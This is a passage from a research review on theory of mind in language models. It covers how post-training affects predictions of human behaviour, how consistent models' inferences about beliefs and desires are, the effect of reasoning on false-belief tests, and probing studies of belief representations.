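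### Open-ended situations

The stories in most of these tests suit the supplied methods because the narrator knows everything and there are only a few possible answers. Wilf and colleagues also tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-life texts. In one, a blogger wonders why someone she likes hasn't replied to a message. There was nothing to filter out, so GPT-3.5 had to guess what the person was thinking. It correctly suggested schoolwork as the reason, but in other cases it made things up, including the whole premise in one case.

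Inverse planning has a similar difficulty with the rejected job applicant who says "I'm fine". Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that she is hurt and hiding it, a 30 percent chance that she doesn't want to talk about it and a 20 percent chance that she really is fine. If the probabilities that she would say "I'm fine" in these cases are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then hearing her say it changes the chances to 45, 31 and 24 percent. The calculation is correct, but the chances barely change, so the answer still depends mostly on what we assumed at the start. If she has already accepted a better job but that possibility isn't on the list, no amount of evidence will add it.

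Language models may do poorly even when given correct information about mental states. Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on DynToM, in which characters' beliefs and feelings change over several scenes. The model got only 42 percent right when given tables of the characters' mental states, compared with 36 percent without them.

Inverse planning is easier to apply when the possible goals are few and known. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses it for a robot that builds something with a person but can't see the person's target design. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible design and compares the predictions with what the person did.

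Designers can build in less structure for less predictable situations. AutoToM lets a language model choose the variables, but only from a short list of goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes building in only a language, called memo, in which to write a new model for each situation. In one example, Zoe meets Ali in a bar and infers that he probably works nearby. In another model, she uses that inference the next day to decide where to look for him. The researchers wrote these models themselves, so a machine using memo in an unfamiliar situation would still have to work out what to put in the model.

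Models could also be taught the method by example. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies an assistant that recommends flights and learns a user's preferences from her choices. It compares a language model trained on the user's true choices with one trained on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which starts out uncertain and updates after every round. The second model's training examples show how a good guess should change with the evidence, even when the guess turns out to be wrong. But the preferences concern only departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which are much easier to represent than the reasons someone might have for saying "I'm fine".

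## Whether post-training makes models better or worse at predicting people

Suppose Rosa lends her neighbour a ladder and he returns it broken without mentioning the damage. A week later he asks to borrow her drill. Many people will say that Rosa should bring up the ladder, but if we ask them what she will do, they may well say that she will pretend she can't find the drill. Social scientists call an account of how people should act normative and an account of how they do act descriptive, and we need the descriptive one to predict what Rosa will do.

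Pretraining text includes both advice columns and stories about people who make excuses. Preference training adds ratings of a chatbot's replies, and raters tend to favour honest and considerate ones. Suppose 70 percent of people in Rosa's position would make an excuse, 30 percent would bring up the ladder, and a base model has learned these proportions. If bringing up the ladder gets one extra point of reward and β is 0.5, the formula for the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of that response by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 30 to 76 percent. This may improve the chatbot's own behaviour, but 76 percent is far too high as a forecast of whether Rosa will bring up the ladder.

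The forecast gets worse only if training changes what the model predicts Rosa will do, as well as how the model itself behaves. The raters never said that Rosa would be honest. Many honest people expect excuses from others, and a model could also learn to be honest while still predicting that other people will make excuses. Post-training has also improved some models' answers to questions about false beliefs, so we can't assume that it harms prediction.

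### Ten thousand decisions in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 open-weight base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller tells a buyer about a product in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer decides whether to believe the seller and buy. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to deal with another partner. The last group is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but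 prefer different options. People played these two games for ten rounds. All the opponents were language models. Participants weren't told this in the first three games, and in the last two they knew only that it was possible.

To get a prediction, the researchers give a model the rules and everything that has happened so far, followed by an unfinished line that records the player's decision. They then read off the probabilities of the possible next words. Suppose a player has just been offered $40 out of $100, and the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The predicted chance of acceptance is

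0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

Each decision counts as 1 if the player accepted the offer and 0 if not. A model's score is the correlation between its predicted probabilities and these values. The score depends mostly on whether the model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accept, and less on the exact probabilities. A model that gave 0.6 to every accepted offer and 0.5 to every rejected one would have a perfect correlation.

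| Game | Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Shapira and colleagues counted only 235 of the 480 comparisons. They left out those in which either model often favoured words that weren't decisions, or in which both models predicted poorly. With all 480 included, base models still won 380 to 100.

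Some of the differences were large. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions, while the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27. So the post-trained model tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to the offers that people turned down. Overconfidence alone would rarely cause this, because it makes predictions too extreme but leaves them in roughly the right order. Still, none of the base models predicted people very well, with the best correlations at about 0.5.

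The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Developers train chatbots on a chat format, which has markers that show who is speaking, and base models on plain text. The first test gave each model the format it was trained on. When both received plain text, base models won five comparisons for every one they lost. Even when both received the chat format, the ratio was 5.3 to 1.

Post-trained models might also have been saying what they would do themselves instead of predicting what a participant would do. To test this, Shapira and colleagues reworded the bargaining and negotiation prompts. Base models won 105 to 3 when the prompt told the models to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. Four other wordings left too few usable pairs, mainly because base models no longer answered with one of the decision words. Base models are sensitive to wording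 in this way, so researchers who want their predictions have to write the prompt carefully.

### One-shot games, lotteries and first rounds

Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models when there was no history to take into account. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of base and post-trained models on 2,416 games that people had played only once, and the post-trained model did better in 57 pairs. It also did better in 62 of 90 pairs on 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60 percent chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80 percent chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

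The same reversal appeared within the long games. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. They also led in the first round of negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), though these two leads could be due to chance.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model's predictions more normative, meaning closer to what game theory recommends. This improves predictions when people roughly follow the theory, but worsens them when people are reacting to a history of insults and broken promises. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). The improvement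 in these games also suggests that post-training had not simply damaged the models, which would have made them worse at everything.

But "normative" has two meanings here. Raters approve of people who cooperate, while in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma the Nash equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. If training on approval were the only cause, post-trained models should have moved away from the equilibrium in such games. They are close to it instead, which looks more like the result of training on textbook problems with correct answers. The researchers mention that one-shot games are common in the text models learn from.

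The one-shot result is also less secure than the others. The paper's appendix lists near-zero correlations with human choices for both kinds of model on these games, although the researchers say they excluded pairs in which both correlations were below 0.3. The lottery figures are consistent, but they suggest a simpler explanation for part of the advantage. Post-training may help mostly by getting a weaker base model to make sense of the question. It raised Yi-34B's correlation from 0.48 to 0.82 but lowered Qwen2-72B's from 0.81 to 0.72. The largest Qwen base models already predicted these choices well, and all of them got worse after post-training.

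### Psych-201

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect across a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, has transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every answer. In one experiment, people decided whether strings such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" were English words. One participant said that "seaplane" wasn't, and a model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to mistakes like this.

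The measure is the same loss used in pretraining, calculated only on the participants' responses. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, had an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 21 percent. To compare a base model with its post-trained version, the researchers divided the difference in loss for each experiment by the standard deviation. This gives an effect size called Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

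Post-trained models did worse in almost every comparison, but not by much. The average d was 0.11 after instruction tuning, 0.14 after training for reasoning, and 0.07 after training to process images. Greater certainty explains only part of this, because the models' most probable answer also matched people's choices less often. Greater certainty alone would have left that answer unchanged.

The gap has grown in the Qwen family. The average d for instruction tuning was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the newer chatbots predict people worse than the older ones.

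The Psych-201 results are harder to relate to social understanding. Of the roughly 110 studies that the researchers list as new to the dataset, seven use economic games and two concern moral judgment. A few others involve reading people's intentions or interpreting what they say. Most use tasks such as judging which of two patches is brighter or learning which slot machine pays best. One of the seven economic game studies also supplied the repeated two-player games that Shapira and colleagues used, so their results and the Psych-201 results are not entirely independent.

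Post-training reduced models' ability to predict people most in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in these areas because people's errors and habits show up in their writing, and that training for correct answers then removes the errors. This is a separate cause from training for approval. A model trained to reason correctly may predict that people will reason correctly too.

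The researchers also tested whether personal details help a model predict someone's choices. They put a short interview before the transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. This had practically no effect on the predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02), even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcript already includes the person's earlier choices, so the personal details add little.

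### Training on what people did

If post-training makes predictions worse because of what it rewards, then rewarding accurate predictions should help. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had already built Centaur, intended as a general model of human cognition, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B to predict participants' choices in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues later used Centaur to check whether post-training always makes predictions worse. On Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data, Centaur did better than its base model, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. This is evidence that post-training can improve predictions of people, including on new tasks.

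Reinforcement learning can serve the same purpose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a study that applied GRPO to people's choices between risky options and found that the model's written reasoning contributed to its accuracy. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Chiron to predict individuals and populations together. Chiron predicted individuals up to 28.4 percent better than leading general models.

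Success of this kind doesn't require understanding anyone's mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur contains no account of how people think and would probably fit any data with regular patterns, even data that didn't come from people. This is a fair objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. It matters less to whether post-training has to make predictions worse, and Centaur's results indicate that it doesn't have to.

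### Asking a model for percentages

Shapira's and Binz's groups both judged models by the probabilities of their next words. This suits a base model, which has learned to match the frequencies in its training text. But a chatbot has learned to give good answers, so it may put nearly all of its probability on one option even if it could report, when asked, that people are divided. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that next-word probabilities are usually much more concentrated than real opinion, so it asks models to state percentages instead.

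Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how much this matters. They gave 45 models questions from 20 surveys and experiments and compared each model's prediction with how a group of people had answered. Their score is, in essence,

100 × (1 − error of the model / error of an even split)

where the error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. Suppose 70 percent of people would divert a runaway train and 30 percent would do nothing. An even split is wrong by 20 points. A model that predicts 60 and 40 is wrong by 10 and scores 50.

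The table compares base models, judged by their next-word probabilities, with post-trained versions that stated percentages. Every post-trained model tested both ways did far better when it stated percentages, and many scored well below zero when judged by their next-word probabilities.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
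| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.2 | – | – | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.3 | – | – | 27.6 |

The larger models predicted people better after post-training. In the two larger OLMo 2 models, SFT lowered the score and preference training then raised it. If rewarding approval made predictions worse, we would expect preference training to lower the score. The drop after SFT may partly reflect the change in method, since the score then also depends on how well a model can state sensible percentages. Centaur, judged by its next-word probabilities, scored 8.5, which is better than its base model but only about half the score of the ordinary chatbot version of Llama.

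Post-training still made predictions worse on the questions that divided people most. On questions that nearly everyone answered the same way, it raised scores by up to 40 points, but the benefit shrank as opinion became more divided. Base and post-trained models scored equally at an entropy of about 0.8, where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is an even split. With two options, that corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training raised the average score by 6.5 points through effects such as better instruction following, and lowered it by 1.7 points by making the predictions too concentrated.

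Letting models reason first made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, scored 40.8 without reasoning and 39.5 with it. The researchers suspect that careful deliberation suits these questions badly because people often answer them by rule of thumb. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) similarly distinguishes finding the best move in a negotiation from reproducing the moves people make. In simulated talks about a regulation, one family of models made varied offers and concessions with reasoning switched on, but did not reach agreement in any of the fifteen runs.

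These results weaken the case that post-training destroys knowledge about people, but they don't overturn the findings from the long games. *SimBench* has only single questions, and post-trained models also did well on single decisions in the other study. When Shapira and colleagues told models to predict a participant, the researchers still read the answer from the next word. We need to test a post-trained model by giving it the full history of a bargaining game, asking it to state the chance that the player accepts, and comparing that with the base model's next-word probability.

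### Individuals and crowds

The newest chatbots have no public base versions to compare them with, but *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they predict people. In economic games with several rounds, each model saw a player's earlier moves and predicted the next one on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 was off by 17.7 points on average, the specialist model Centaur by 23.3 and Llama 3.3 70B by 27. So a general chatbot can beat a specialist at this task, although Claude Opus 5 is also much newer than Centaur.

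Across all the tasks, Centaur ranked 18th of 20 models at predicting individuals but second at reproducing the range of answers in a population. Its predictions varied 93 percent as much as people's real answers, compared with 53 to 70 percent for the leading general models. Some of this narrowness is reasonable, because a forecaster who can't tell two people apart will make the smallest errors by predicting something near the middle for both. But taken together, her forecasts would understate how much people differ.

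Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two general models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The models' predictions of populations improved by 46 to 63 percent, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4 to 12 percent. It seems to be much easier to learn how people vary than to learn what a particular person will do. Other evidence of how a person thinks helps most in predicting that person. Given only someone's demographic details, Claude Opus 5 correctly guessed 31 percent of their answers to a personality questionnaire. When it could see all their other answers, it guessed the missing one correctly 49 percent of the time.

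## Whether models have a consistent understanding of minds

A model could predict people fairly well from many separate patterns. It might have learned that hungry characters go to the kitchen and that jealous ones read other people's letters, without connecting the two. People seem to have a more unified understanding. If we know that Jason dislikes oranges, we expect him to pass them over in a shop and to remove them from a fruit salad. We can also guess that he dislikes them from seeing him pass them over.

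In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) argue that only a unified account of how mental states cause behaviour counts as a theory of mind. The account has to be coherent, abstract and consistent. Coherent means that it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. Abstract means that it works the same way whether the situation involves fruit or films. Consistent means that the same account both predicts what someone will do and explains what they did.

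A model's understanding of minds can be consistent without matching the human one. A model that expected everyone to choose what they dislike would be wrong about people, but its theory could still be general and consistent. Most tests compare a model's answers with human answers, so they could miss a strange but systematic theory, and a model could also get full marks by using a collection of tricks.

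### Fruit and films

In the first task, GPT-4o had to predict which of two containers Jason would open. He stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes either both fruits or only one. Muchovej and colleagues gave the model all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket".

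The actual contents shouldn't affect his choice, which leaves 27 combinations of belief and desire. Jason should cross the room in only four of them, where he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does. Always answering "box" would be right 85 percent of the time. GPT-4o did more than always answer "box", and its answers agreed best with a rule-based model that uses beliefs, desires and distance, and less well with simpler models that leave some of these out.

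The second task sets the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. Each film is action, romance or a mixture. Every fruit problem has a matching film problem, and a model that applies the same understanding of minds to both should give matching answers. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's answers in the two settings correlated.

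| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between fruit and films |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well from one setting to the other, but the settings are less alike than the researchers assume. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, whereas someone who dislikes romance has to sit through all of an action-romance. He might sensibly wait for the pure action film, although under the matching rule he should take the first one. Differences between the tasks could explain some of the mismatch, but they wouldn't explain why the inferences about desires had almost nothing in common.

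The test of consistency doesn't have this problem, because it stays within one setting. Suppose Jason thinks that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and the model gives a 90 percent chance that he walks to the basket if he likes only apples, and 10 percent if he likes both or only oranges. If he does walk to the basket, and the three tastes were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

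0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82

as the chance that he likes only apples. A consistent model should say roughly this when someone asks it directly what Jason likes. GPT-4o's direct answers did not match the ones calculated from its own predictions. The researchers also tried a more lenient check, in which the inferred mental state only had to lead the model back to the action it was meant to explain. GPT-4o fell short of a perfect score on that too.

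They conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated. That seems too strong, since a model can be imperfect on the lenient check and still be fairly consistent. They deliberately avoided using people as the standard, so the study doesn't show how consistent people would be.

The result comes from one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in November 2024. They took most of its answers directly from its next-word probabilities, without letting it reason first. They expect other models to perform similarly, because language models have trouble recovering causes from statistical patterns, but they did not test this.

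### Consistency and accuracy

Training can make a model's answers more consistent without making them much more accurate. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (2024) tested models on what the speakers in a dialogue believe (first-order) and what they believe about each other's beliefs (second-order). Fine-tuning the open-weight model Mistral raised its overall accuracy by only about 3 points. But the share of statements for which it got every question right rose from 20 to 61 percent, and the correlation between its first-order and second-order accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.90. The errors were concentrated in fewer statements, as they would be if the model had formed a single interpretation of each statement, which was sometimes wrong.

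Speakers in a conversation usually share a belief once someone has stated it, so a model could also get whole sets of questions right or wrong together simply by giving the same answer at every level of nesting.

By contrast, Rivière and colleagues found signs of a trade-off in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Late in pretraining, its accuracy on the passages about David and the wine abruptly rose for false-belief passages without the word "thinks" and, at the same time, fell for true-belief passages with it. A growing tendency to name the starting place would produce both changes, even if the model understood no better what David knows.

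### What reasoning adds

Reasoning in writing before answering might help a model apply one account of minds throughout. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude established psychological tests. These included Sally-Anne stories, stories about sarcasm and double bluffs, and nested questions such as whether Ama thought Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. GPT-5 made one partial mistake across all the tests.

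These tests are well known, and some models' reasoning included statements that the story was a classic false-belief test. So the researchers wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations. Counting half marks, Claude scored 71 percent with reasoning and 50 percent without it, and GPT-5 scored 68 percent. No model got full marks on any of the four stories in which a container was transparent or an object was on something instead of in it.

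In one of these scenes, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. Adu would see it there when he came back, but Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that a reader has to picture these scenes to see what has changed. Claude's reasoning points to a simpler explanation, that it had apparently recognised the plot and stopped checking the details.

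The researchers think that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do. In their best example, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe his own label. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. But it began its reply by telling them they were right to question the answer, so it may have taken "Why?" as a sign of a mistake and switched to the only other answer. A model trained on approval could do that without understanding Jake any better.

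The same paper reprints results that Hyunwoo Kim and others obtained on a reworded version of ToMi. The results cover OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, which can do more or less reasoning on a question.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning training | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
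| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini gained 37 points on questions about false beliefs and lost 37 on questions about true ones. It answered more often that a character was mistaken, but got no better at identifying when that was so. Its false-belief score alone would make it look as if reasoning had solved the problem. More effort did help o1, mostly on true beliefs. The models that do badly on true beliefs may treat an obvious question as a trick, as some children seem to.

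### When longer reasoning hurts

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench, a broad multiple-choice test of beliefs, emotions and intentions, but slightly worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. On Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55 percent and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 69 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 84 percent with the least reasoning effort and 69 percent with the most.

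Gong and colleagues blame "slow thinking". They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, but that in social questions a long chain of thought tends to stray from a good first impression and replace it. They also think that answer options distract reasoning models, which try to justify one of the options instead of working through the story. When they removed the options, R1's score on Hi-ToM rose from 55 to 69 percent.

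These results may instead be due to the study's limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which applied wherever the settings allowed. English text averages a little over four characters per token, so a model would reach that limit after roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Most of R1's errors on Hi-ToM were in responses of that length, so R1 may not have finished many of those answers. Unfinished answers would also explain why the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved from 48 to 71 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. If o3's limit included its hidden reasoning, its decline could have the same cause.

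Unfinished answers are less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where errors were less concentrated in long responses. These losses ranged from half a point for o3, compared with GPT-4o, to about 6 points for the small Qwen3. The results suggest that reasoning training helps little on ordinary conversations, but they are weak evidence that thinking longer about minds is itself harmful.

### Drawing out an ability or creating one

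If reasoning training only makes models more reliable, the ability must come from somewhere earlier, presumably pretraining. One way to find out is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. Suppose it succeeds 5 percent of the time. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 0.96

If a base model occasionally solves a problem and the trained model solves it on almost every attempt, training has made a rare success common. If the base model fails thousands of times on a problem the trained model can solve, training has probably added an ability. Yang Yue and others made this comparison with a measure called pass@k and found that reinforcement learning mostly helped models solve problems that their base models could already solve sometimes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* proposes the same comparison for theory of mind, such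 as between DeepSeek-R1 and its public base model.

Comparing models over repeated attempts requires sets of linked questions, such as Kosinski's sixteen-part tasks. Guessing almost never passes such a set, so a base model that passed occasionally would need to have some form of the ability being tested. The usual questions are unsuitable because someone guessing between two answers, such as a basket and a box, will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9 percent of the time.

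A few examples in the prompt can also bring out an ability that a base model doesn't show without them. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told base models that a cup is really red but Anna believes it is blue. When asked for the real colour without any examples, the models tended to repeat whichever colour came last. After a few solved examples, they correctly gave both the colour Anna believed the cup to be and its real colour. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so the models could not just copy them. A few examples can't teach a model much, so the models must already have been able to distinguish the believed colour from the real one.

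### FANToM in 2026

FANToM, the test based on conversations that people join and leave, comes close to measuring consistency. It has several kinds of questions about the same fact: what a person believes, who could answer a question about it, and who has a certain piece of information. A reader with one clear picture of the conversation should do about equally well on all of them, as the graduate students who took the test did.

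In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, got every question right for 12 percent of the conversations. In a 2026 re-run on 174 of the 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 got every question right in 67.4 percent of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 percent. Humans scored 87.5 percent in the original study. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the re-run's, because the original study graded answers with fixed rules and the re-run used a small language model. But the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and humans is much larger than the sampling error on 174 sets, which is about 7 points either way.

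The newer models did well when choosing between two statements of what someone believes. They did worse when listing everyone who knew something, sometimes including people who didn't know it and sometimes leaving out people who did. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard it. In another, GPT-5.5 missed that Cash had learned something from a remark made in front of him, because nobody had said outright that he knew it.

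At least one of the supposed errors is debatable. In the scenario, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. He later greets a newcomer called Nina as though she were Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition. One model answered that he thinks she does, which is reasonable if he has confused the two women.

The scoring is so strict that a model could get nearly 98 percent of the individual questions right and still score 67 percent on whole sets. The difference between question types is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than the total score.

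*OmniToM* (2026) has models list the beliefs in a story and then label each one, for example by whether it is true and where the character got it. This can reveal when a model reaches the right answer without having kept track of every character's beliefs.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Another way to look for a consistent account is to examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some label from those numbers. If a is the list of activations at one point in the model, the probe calculates

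P(label is true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes on two 7-billion-parameter chatbots. The probes could tell separately whether a statement was true according to the main character and whether it was true according to a reader who knows everything. The reader's view was easier to detect.

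*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this to twelve Pythia and Llama 2 models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Probes could detect what was really in the pitcher from the models' first layers, but what Noor believed only from the middle layers. They detected Noor's belief better in larger models. SFT or RLHF also improved detection, especially in smaller models. This is early evidence that post-training changes how a model represents other people's beliefs, as well as how it answers.

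Probes can find patterns that have nothing to do with belief, so the researchers also trained some on shuffled labels. Those did no better than chance, which suggests that the original probes had found information about belief. But the representations were fragile. Changes to the prompt that didn't affect the story's meaning, such as adding ten random tokens, could lower a probe's accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this affected representations of the characters' beliefs much more than those of the all-knowing view. So the failures that Ullman found in models' answers seem to have a counterpart in their internal representations.

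A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Bortoletto and colleagues added a "belief vector", the average difference in activations between contrasting examples, and this corrected some wrong answers.

### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out the steps in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly by studying a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Suppose the model reads that Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. It is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

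As the model processes the story, it gives each character, object and drink a tag for its position, such as "second character" or "second drink". It stores Carla's tag, the cup's tag and the tag "second drink" together at the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their tags to retrieve "second drink". It then uses that tag to retrieve the word "coffee", which it gives as the answer. Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

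To test this account, they ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the model's internal state just before the answer from the second story into the first. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea", so that layer already contained the word itself. When they copied it from a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the middle layers contain only the tag "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. It is hard to see how a model that had only memorised typical answers would behave this way.

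Much of this process is general, and a model could use the same two steps to track whose suitcase is red. A step more specific to minds applies when the story states whether Bob can see what Carla does. If he can't, the right answer about what he thinks is in her cup is "unknown". When the researchers copied in the internal state from a sentence saying that he can see her, the model named the drink instead. So the model has a separate step that gives one character information about what another has done.

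Steele and colleagues studied how a model separates a belief from the truth. In the example of Anna's cup, they found that one part of the activations holds a colour, whether or not it is the true one, and another part selects whose colour to report. They copied the selecting part from a sentence about someone else's belief, with a different object and colour, into a question that the model would normally answer with "red". In every case, the answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and not to the other sentence's colour. Removing this part from OLMo 2 reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96 percent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

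These were mostly base models, so some of the mechanism exists before post-training, which may then reorganize it. In base models, the component that controlled beliefs stated in the text also largely controlled beliefs the model had to infer from what a character saw. After instruction tuning, that overlap weakened in one direction in Qwen2.5, but not in OLMo 2.

A model that has such a mechanism may not always use it when it should. After seeing some examples, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model gave 90 percent correct answers about Anna's stated belief. But when David went to get the wine without having seen it moved, the model almost never favoured the place where he had left it. Steele's and Prakash's stories state what someone believes or whom they can see, while David's story leaves the reader to infer it. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only stories that their model had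 answered correctly, so their account explains how it succeeds but reveals little about why it fails elsewhere.

None of this work covers what people want, which GPT-4o handled worst in the fruit and film tasks. Steele and colleagues say they did not test whether models can predict actions, and take no position on whether what they found counts as representing a belief. To apply Muchovej and colleagues' standard inside a model, researchers would have to find the part that leads it to predict that Jason will walk to the basket. They could then check whether changing that part also changes what the model infers about his tastes and whether it expects him to wait for the later film.

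## Whether right answers about minds carry over into action

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help plan a surprise party for Dana. If asked whether Dana knows about the party, the assistant correctly says no, but it may still copy her in on the invitation.

Riemer and colleagues argue that tests designed for people can ignore this problem, because we can usually assume that someone who predicts what another person will do takes the prediction into account. We can't assume this of language models, so they call most theory-of-mind tests for models "broken". They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward a model misses by not giving the best reply to the partner it actually has. Over T rounds,

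regret = (best possible reward in round 1 − reward received) + … + (best possible reward in round T − reward received)

### Always Rock

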